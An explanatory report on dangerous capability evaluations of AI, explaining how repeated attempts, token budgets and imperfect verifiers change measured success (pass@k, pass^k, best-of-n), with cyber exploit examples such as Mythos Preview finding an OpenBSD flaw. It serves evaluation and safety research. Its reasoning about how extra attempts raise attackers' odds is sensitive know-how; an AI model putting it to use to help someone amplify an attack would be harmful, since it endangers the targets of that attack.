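# Accounting for attempts and computing budget in dangerous capability evaluations of AI

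## Why the number of tries changes a test result

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or working out how to make a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test developers' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, defines evaluations in general as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain" and says they differ widely in cost and in how strong their evidence is.

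An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can complete a set of tasks. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testers of dangerous capabilities also have to work out how much closer the model brings a given actor to a given harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. The answer can differ a lot between a novice and a state. The guide separates these tests from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if the person giving it orders is malicious.

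Evaluation results can affect which safeguards a developer applies and how it releases a model. The safety policies of the large developers name capability thresholds, which are levels of danger at which the developer promises extra safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down, although it had not confirmed that Astra had these capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, refers to preliminary evidence that Astra may meet the "Critical" threshold in the company's framework. By September, OpenAI planned a broad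 release in which only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

Ruling out a dangerous capability is hard partly because a model often does worse in a test than it could. It may refuse the task, get the format of a command wrong, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its allowance unused. Elicitation means overcoming these obstacles so that the test shows the model's best performance. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists several methods: fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), teams of agents, better prompts, and whatever tools help most. It adds that testers should extrapolate from the resources they used to those that the relevant attackers would have. The reviewers scored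 the framework at 75% on this point and wanted more detail on the resources it assumes attackers would have. That detail matters because those resources include the number of tries an attacker can make, which affects the test result.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a step called sampling. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Since every draw depends on the text so far, one unusual token near the beginning, such as a guess about which file contains a flaw, can lead to a very different answer.

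A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If token *i* has score *z*<sub>i</sub> and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*). For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at 0.5 and 67 to 33 at 2. Close to zero, the software practically always picks the most probable token, and most of the variation between answers disappears. Identical answers add nothing to the first, so a tester who wants to benefit from repetition needs some randomness.

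Results can vary more with agents. An agent is a model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This may go on for hundreds of steps. The full record of one run, including its reasoning, tool calls and submissions, is called a trajectory. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

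All of this uses inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it applies what it learnt in training to a new input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes inference from training, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). Evaluators often count inference compute in tokens and set a token budget at which they stop a run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates from cyber and software tasks that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a skilled human one minute, millions for an hour of work, and billions for a week.

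### Three ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way is to make more independent attempts. Each attempt has no memory of the others, so a bad idea at the start of one doesn't affect the next, but progress doesn't carry over either. If the ninth attempt gets halfway into a network before its budget runs out, the tenth must start from outside again.

A longer run keeps that progress. The tester raises the token budget so the agent can explore, make mistakes and fix them. Some tasks need this, such as The Last Ones, AISI's practice network for simulated attacks, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that no model it tested could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty attempts of one million tokens each would use the same total number of tokens and, on that evidence, would all fail. The drawback of a long run is that an agent can use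 millions of tokens on an approach that cannot work.

The third way is resubmission, where an agent that submits a wrong answer may try again within the same run, with its earlier work still in view. How much this helps depends on what the agent learns from a failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per run and either told the agent whether each answer was correct or confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission added about 25 percentage points to the success rate with feedback and about 9 without it, so a large part of the gain there came from the feedback. Real attackers sometimes get such feedback, since they can see whether a break-in worked, but they get none on a pathogen recipe they haven't tested.

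None of these methods changes the model's weights. Training does, and it can raise the model's chance of success on every later attempt. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which an older model, Opus 4.6, tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Someone with only the older model could still get an exploit by paying for enough attempts, but the newer model produces them routinely.

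In practice, training a model and giving it a larger computing budget are not fully separate. Elicitation may include fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Training also affects how much a model gains from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that, when budgets were large, newer models usually scored higher than their predecessors because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

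### A task that succeeds 2% of the time

Suppose that a model breaks into a certain test machine in 2% of its attempts. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.98, and the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.13. That leaves a chance of about 87% that at least one succeeds. (Evaluators call this quantity pass@k, here with k equal to 100.)

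| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

The calculation applies to one task with a fixed chance of success, not to an average score across tasks. A model that scores 2% across a hundred tasks might solve two of them every time and the other ninety-eight never, in which case more attempts would not raise its score.

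The 2% and 87% figures are both correct, but neither is a property of the model alone. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a measured rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking what, and how) and the sampling protocol. Testers can change any of the last four and get a different figure from the same model. Which figure is useful depends on who needs it.

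For a developer selling the model as a tool for authorised security testing, the relevant figure is 2%, because customers want the tool to work the first time. By that measure, the product is bad. The same developer's safety team has to count the attempts of all users together after release. A hundred people who try once each make as many attempts as one person who tries a hundred times, so the team has to look much further down the table. Which row it needs depends on how many people will try.

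A defender who runs a network can limit how many attempts an intruder gets. If her systems detect and lock out an intruder after five failed attempts, she faces a risk of about 10% from that intruder, and a better alarm would lower it further. She can't limit attempts when the attacker practises offline on a copy of her software. If she uses the model to look for flaws in her own code, extra attempts help her.

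An attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures, as long as nobody notices them. At a 2% success rate, he will need 50 attempts on average, so his prospects depend on the price of an attempt and whether he can recognise the one that worked. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, and the whole search cost under $20,000. They point out that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The larger figure somewhat overstates the cost of finding this flaw, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. The researchers pointed each agent at a different file, which should work better than pointing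 them all at the same one, so the runs weren't quite repeated attempts at one task.

### Two opposite errors

A tester may wrongly call a model safe because the test stopped too early. A tester who makes five attempts at the 2% task will see five failures about nine times in ten. If the developer then releases the model without safeguards, an attacker who can make a hundred attempts will probably succeed at least once. Short runs can mislead in the same way, since a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. Even a long series of failures needs checking. Anthropic advises engineers that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends using a positive control to find out how much a clean result shows. Testers apply the same procedure to a model known to have the capability and see how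 often the procedure brings it out.

The other error is to call a model capable when its success came from an enormous search. A script that tries every four-digit code will open any lock with a four-digit code within 10,000 tries, without using any knowledge of locks. With enough attempts and a reliable way of spotting success, a poor model can also produce an impressive result, and reporting only the success makes the model look more skilled than it is. If an older model or a crude guessing program succeeds just as often with the same number of tries, the success is no evidence of any special ability in the new model. Such a result can still show a good deal about the danger, because a lock opened by guessing no longer protects what is behind it.

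## Measuring success over several attempts: pass@k and its relatives

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, is the general form of the calculation that turned a 2% success rate into 87% over a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

In a real evaluation, testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts, and usually combine results across many tasks. It is easy to make mistakes in both steps.

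### Origins in code generation

The measure comes from research on software that writes programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. The system tested candidate programs until one passed the test cases or it had used up its budget of trials. Its most probable translation worked for about 25% of the programs. With a budget of 100 trials, the success rate rose to 44.7%.

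Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave pass@k the form that evaluators use today. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 72.3% with 100 (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). These averages hide large differences between problems. On three example problems in the paper, the model's chances of success per attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. A hundred attempts at the hardest of the three would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

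Chen and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature rises with k. For a smaller Codex model it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Higher temperatures make the answers more varied, which helps over many attempts because only one answer has to be right. A tester who measures p at a low temperature and puts it into the formula may therefore underestimate what an attacker, who can raise the temperature, could achieve.

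### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and check whether any of them succeeds. Each task then scores either 0 or 1, and on hard tasks the score depends largely on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

Suppose that c of n attempts succeeded, and that we pick k of the n at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k that n items can form. C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

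1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, the attempts can form 120 different groups of three, and 56 of those groups contain only failures. The pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that if many testers repeated the whole experiment, their estimates would average out to the true value. Any group of k attempts chosen without looking at the results is equivalent to an experiment with k attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The expected share of all such groups that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

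Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the original formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Suppose, as a simpler case, that a task has a true success rate of 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%, and a tester makes two attempts.

| Successes in two attempts | How often this happens | Shortcut | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
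| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

The curve 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> flattens as p rises, so a lucky run of attempts raises the shortcut's estimate less than an equally unlucky run lowers it. Chen and colleagues explain the bias differently, noting that the shortcut amounts to drawing k attempts from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can count twice.

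The shortcut can greatly understate a dangerous capability, which makes the model look safer than it is. On the 2% task from the previous section, a tester who makes 100 attempts and uses the shortcut will report a pass@100 of 72% on average, when the true value is 87%. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when the number of attempts was more than five times k, and that the same model could seem better just because the tester had made more attempts.

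Some evaluators still use the shortcut. LatticeFlow's *Per-sample Trials*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, gives a pass@5 of 98.976% for three successes in five attempts. The unbiased estimator gives 100%, because at least one of the five attempts succeeded. For a single task, 99% looks more sensible, but averaging over hundreds of tasks largely cancels out random errors and doesn't remove the shortcut's bias.

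Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the unbiased estimator works only when n is at least k. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires a statistical model of how hard the tasks are. The estimator is also very noisy when n is close to k. On the 2% task, where pass@10 is 18%, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, compared with 8 points for an estimate from 200 attempts.

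If no attempt succeeds, the estimator returns zero for every k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this doesn't prove the true probability is zero. The usual estimate of the standard error is also zero, which makes the result look certain. Testers who hope to rule out a dangerous capability will have to interpret this kind of result.

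### Averaging over tasks

The score for a set of tasks is found by calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging the results. Suppose model A always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 10% with one attempt. With 22 attempts, model A still scores 10%, but model B scores 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or 90%. A tester who averaged the single-attempt success rates first and then put 10% into the formula would report 90% for both.

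Real models are somewhere in between. If Codex had had the same 28.8% chance on every HumanEval problem, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 46.8%, so Codex's chance on many of the problems must have been much lower than 28.8%.

Testers of dangerous capabilities routinely use this kind of score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by the UK's AISI, reports that the newest models solved 55% of the institute's private hacking exercises at least once in ten attempts. AISI describes such pass rates as the main statistics it reports. The 55% shows the share of exercises within the models' reach, but it counts an exercise solved once the same as one solved ten times.

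Extra attempts can't make up for a shortage of tasks either. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure was 7.3, because a different set of 20 tasks might have been easier or harder.

### Reliable success, and choosing without an answer key

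A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs it to succeed consistently, not just once in ten attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task with success probability p, pass^k equals p<sup>k</sup>, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The shortcut (c/n)<sup>k</sup> is biased upward and makes the agent look too reliable, whereas the equivalent shortcut for pass@k is biased downward.

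Their benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Newer models on harder tests show similar gaps. According to LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, the strongest model on Thinkingbox, a 2026 benchmark of business tasks, scored 65% with one attempt and 25% on pass^20.

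Pass^k also measures how reliably a model refuses a harmful request over repeated attempts. A model that refuses 98% of the time has a pass^100 of only 13%.

Neither measure gives the success rate of a user who has a hundred answers and no way to check them. That user can take a majority vote, which usually means submitting the most common answer, though a stricter version requires more than half of the answers to agree. The usual version can work even if the right answer is fairly rare, provided that the wrong answers are scattered, but it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Voting also needs answers that can match, such as numbers. Two working exploits may have hardly a line in common, so they can't be counted as the same answer.

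Best-of-n is more flexible. The user draws n answers, ranks them by a chosen rule and submits the top one. Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on programming problems. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the benchmark's tests were used to pick the answer. Picking the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of how typical the answer is for the model, gave 44.5%, so most of the gain from the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

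The two imaginary models show how far the measures can differ:

| Measure | What it shows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often a single attempt works | 10% | 10% |
| pass@22 | What is reachable | 10% | 90% |
| pass^22 | What is dependable | 10% | almost 0% |
| Majority vote over 22 answers | What a user gets from the most common answer | 10% | from almost 0% (all wrong answers agree) to 67% (no two agree) |
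| Best-of-22 | What a user gets from a selection rule | 10% | 10% (random choice) to 90% (perfect choice) |

The choice of measure can change the verdict on a real model too. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. With one attempt, the trained version did better in all five business settings they tested, by 4 to 15 percentage points. With 20 attempts, the two were almost indistinguishable. (Researchers disagree about what such results say about reinforcement learning.)

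### What pass@k takes for granted

The formula multiplies the chances of failure together, which is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance p whatever happened in the others. Singh and Singh (2026) note in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the set-up must also stay the same throughout, including the token limit and the scoring software. The hardware matters too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

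Conditions that vary between sessions can make attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose that the target machine is impossible to break into in four out of five test sessions, and that each attempt in the remaining sessions has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate is 2%, as before. But if all hundred attempts take place in one session, the chance of at least one success is about 20%, compared with 87% if the attempts were independent.

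Caching can accidentally do the same damage. To save money, evaluation software may store a model's answer and return it when the same prompt comes up again. A hundred attempts would then produce a hundred copies of one answer, and pass@100 would equal pass@1. AISI's *Caching*, part of the manual for the institute's Inspect software, describes how Inspect prevents this by storing each repetition's answers separately, unless the user switches this off.

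Shared memory usually pushes the result the other way. If an agent's notes or half-finished files carry over from run to run, the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. A misleading note could also spoil all the later runs. Either way, the result measures one long search rather than k independent attempts. The same is true when a system learns from its failures. Kulal and colleagues' paper is a precursor of pass@k, but its 100 trials were not independent, because the system never tried the same program twice and its best versions used error messages to work out which line to replace.

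Testers sometimes count the wrong thing as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), on the reliability and security of AI-written code, shows that pass@k comes out far too high if software counts the unit tests on a single program as separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, even though both programs are wrong and the model made only one attempt at each.

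Pass@k also counts every attempt equally, whether it runs for a minute or all night. Testers can limit this problem with a cap on each attempt. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to break into computer systems, set the cap at $0.75 per attempt at a challenge. This makes the attempts roughly comparable, although one that ends early still costs less than one that reaches the cap.

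The last assumption is that someone recognises the success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k answers, but real checkers make mistakes. Even with a perfect checker, random guessing can produce a high pass@k when there are few possible answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k* (an unrelated paper with the same title), tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a model without special training in reasoning reached a pass@k of 100%. Random guessing among 30 values has a 97% chance of finding the right answer within 100 attempts.

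### Proposals to replace or supplement pass@k

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Model A has a Cover@τ of 10% at every threshold above zero. Model B has 100% up to a threshold of 0.1 and 0% above that. The full curve therefore distinguishes rare successes from reliable ones. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weights k(1 − τ)<sup>k−1</sup>. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@100 depends mostly on whether the model ever succeeds.

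In one set of experiments on calculus problems, the training method with the highest single-attempt score (59.7%) ranked third when a problem counted as solved only if the success rate was at least 80%. A related measure, G-Pass@k, requires at least a fraction τ of k attempts to succeed. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that it equals pass@k when τ is close to zero and pass^k when τ is 1.

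An attacker can use a different model for each attempt. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for coding agents, defines a version of pass@k with one attempt from each of k different agents. To estimate it for a task, the tester multiplies the agents' observed failure rates on that task and subtracts the product from 1. If two agents like model A each always solve a different tenth of the tasks, two attempts by either one solve 10% of the tasks, while one attempt by each solves 20%, an increase that testing one model at a time would miss.

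Other researchers want better accounts of uncertainty. Many papers run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 trajectories on a software benchmark and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

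Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, go furthest and recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the estimate after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The method also gives a range of plausible values, and they advise against declaring one model better than another while their ranges overlap. They ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and counted how many attempts per problem each method needed before its ranking settled. On one set, the Bayesian method needed about 44 attempts and pass@k about 70. On two others, pass@k often failed to settle on the reference ranking.

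That comparison is weaker evidence against pass@k than it seems. The reference ranking used the models' average success rate over 80 attempts, which is pass@1, and the Bayesian method with an even prior always ranks models in the same order as their average success. Hariri and colleagues therefore judged pass@k by how well it estimated a pass@1 ranking. On their measure, models A and B would tie however long the test ran, although one of them can solve nine times as many tasks in 22 attempts.

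The ranges are more useful for safety than the rankings, because they don't shrink to nothing when every attempt fails. But they then depend heavily on the prior. After five failures, an even prior gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 7 and a 94% chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts. Nearly all of that 94% comes from the prior, under which a success rate above 2% was already 98% likely before the test began. Hariri and colleagues suggest that results from an older version of a model could supply a better prior. That is risky for a dangerous capability, because the test is meant to show whether the new version can do what the old one couldn't.

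## Verifiers: who picks out the successful attempt

Pass@k assumes there is a verifier, something that can pick out the successful attempt. The verifier can be a test program, a person, another model or a real-world outcome, as when a stolen password opens an account.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, separates finding a right answer from recognising it:

chance of ending up with a right answer = pass@k × chance of choosing a right answer when there is one

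More attempts raise pass@k, but they also add wrong answers to choose from. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved 27% of the problems on average with one attempt. With enough attempts, at least one was right on 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%.

### What an imperfect verifier does to a rare success

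Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. So only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right. More attempts add right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the 17% doesn't change.

In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then an accepted answer is right with probability

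pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a user draws k attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar shows that the user's chance of submitting a right answer is the fraction above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. Here s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts a given attempt.

| Attempts | At least one is right (pass@k) | The submitted answer is right |
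|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

Whether a verifier is accurate enough depends on how f, the share of wrong answers it accepts, compares with p, the share of attempts that succeed. When only 1% of attempts succeed, f has to be below about 1% before an accepted answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers is not accurate enough. If f is 0.5%, accepted answers are right 67% of the time, and if f is 0.01%, they are right 99% of the time. Rejecting right answers does less damage. A verifier that rejects half of them but never accepts a wrong one only doubles the number of attempts needed.

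The 17% limit applies to a user who gets one chance to use an answer. If he can try the accepted answers one after another, he needs about six real trials per success, compared with a hundred without a verifier. That is a big saving if each trial is expensive.

Scoring software is also a verifier, and the more attempts it scores, the more likely it is to pass a wrong answer. If it passes 1% of wrong answers at random, a model that can't do a task will score 1% on it with a single attempt but about 63% at pass@100. A tester who reports a success found after many attempts should therefore have somebody check the successful trajectory.

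### The limit on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). Some researchers hoped at the time that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, both have extended versions with many more tests, so Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

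Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. In many cases, a weak model's passing program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so the weak model could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many attempts it made.

They also calculated how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm, assuming that computing is free. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison.

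The best number of attempts is so low because tasks differ in difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the HumanEval tasks were classed as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests caught 75% of wrong programs, so a program that passes is right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Since the model usually solves an easy task on the first attempt, after two rejected programs in a row there is a 97% chance that the task is hard. From then on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

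These models are now well out of date, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and holds for any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers. The advice to stop after a few attempts applies less well to attackers, because it depends on the harm done by releasing faulty software. Someone who tries exploits on his own machine loses almost nothing when one fails and usually notices the failure at once.

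Later work is also more encouraging about weak models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both writers and checkers of answers, and found that weak models' mistakes are easier to catch. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma models of different sizes, the gap between them shrank by 76%. Iyengar found the same pattern on HumanEval, where the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so most of its accepted programs are right even though its wrong ones tend to be nearly right. Checks that were good enough for last year's model may therefore accept more of the new model's failures.

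### How good model-based verifiers have become

Where no test exists, a user can ask a model to choose the best attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare trajectories in pairs and score each one on a 20-point scale. They averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which avoids the ties that are common when a model just names a score. They then submitted the trajectory that did best in a tournament of these comparisons.

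| Benchmark | Single attempt | Model chooses | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks, 5 attempts) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, one attempt by each of 3 models) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The choosing model therefore captured 38% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25% on the second.

Verifiers do better if they can run their own checks. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents works out what the task requires, inspects the files an attempt has produced and tests them. On a later version of Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 86 tasks, and the agents chose a successful attempt on 80. Only 36 of the tasks had both successful and failed attempts. The agents got 30 of these right, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' method using the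 same underlying model. The score is slightly generous because it counts a task as solved if a successful attempt ties for first place. The agents also tried 4,083 inputs on a program for analysing matrices and found an error that the benchmark's own tests had missed. However, when the agents checked another agent's work as it went along, the whole process took about ten times as long.

Judging an attempt by reading alone is still unreliable. The best model in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7% on written proofs of olympiad problems, averaging its success rates on correct and incorrect proofs. If it misjudged both kinds of proof at the same rate, and only 1% of the proofs were correct, about 7% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

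In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that different types of verifier make different errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. Unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved an answer that consisted of a single colon. Software that checks formal proofs comes closest to a perfect verifier, but it can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

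Asking several judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers. Their errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. A third of the wrong maths answers Iyengar examined fooled at least six of eight judges. Repeated judging did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where taking the majority of nine verdicts on each answer instead of a single verdict raised the success rate with 64 attempts by 4.8 points.

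A model can also write its own tests, but these may contain the same misunderstanding as its answers. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes how, in code generation, a false premise in the task description can lead the evidence to favour programs that share it, even when a correct program is among the candidates. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) shows how to find out which of three problems caused such a failure: no candidate is correct, the tests give correct and incorrect programs the same results, or the test results differ but the rule for combining them picks an incorrect program. More attempts can fix only the first problem.

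### Cyber, biology, chemistry and written plans

Repeated attempts work well for finding software flaws because a proposed flaw, like a sudoku solution, is much easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* calls this asymmetry of verification. If an agent proposes an input that should crash a program, the attacker can test it by running the program. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used, automates this check and counts an input only if it crashes the flawed version of a program and leaves the repaired version running. Each check takes very little compute, and a persuasive but wrong answer can't pass it, so pass@k is a fair measure of what an attacker could obtain. Other cyber tasks give weaker signals. For example, an intruder may know that he has got into a network but not whether he has set off an alarm.

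In biology and chemistry, the final check on a procedure is usually a physical test. The test requires equipment, materials and often days or weeks, and it may be dangerous, so a user can run only a few, however many procedures the model writes. Evaluators generally avoid dangerous experiments and instead use questions with known answers or have experts grade written procedures. A high pass@k on such an evaluation shows that the model usually produced a right answer among its k attempts, but this helps a novice little if he has no answer key. An expert may be able to spot the one sound procedure among twenty, so the same set of answers can help him much more than a novice, who may do no better than picking at random. Some steps in a long procedure do have quick and harmless checks, and a user can easily repeat those steps.

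The only ways to check a written plan, such as one for a fraud or a disinformation campaign, may be to ask an expert or to carry it out. Experts can disagree, and a persuasive plan may not work. The highest expert grade among fifty plans would reflect lucky grading as well as good planning. It is better to have a realistic user or a model choose one plan without seeing any grades, and then have experts grade that plan.

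| Task | Who or what spots a success | Most useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit tested on the attacker's own copy of the software | The software, at once and almost free | pass@k, with k set by the computing budget |
| Attack on a live, monitored system | The target, but each failure carries a risk | Chance of success before being stopped |
| Biological or chemical procedure | A laboratory test | Success rate of the procedures a realistic user would choose, with k set by the tests he can afford |
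| Written plan | An expert | Average grade of a single plan, or the grade of one chosen in advance |

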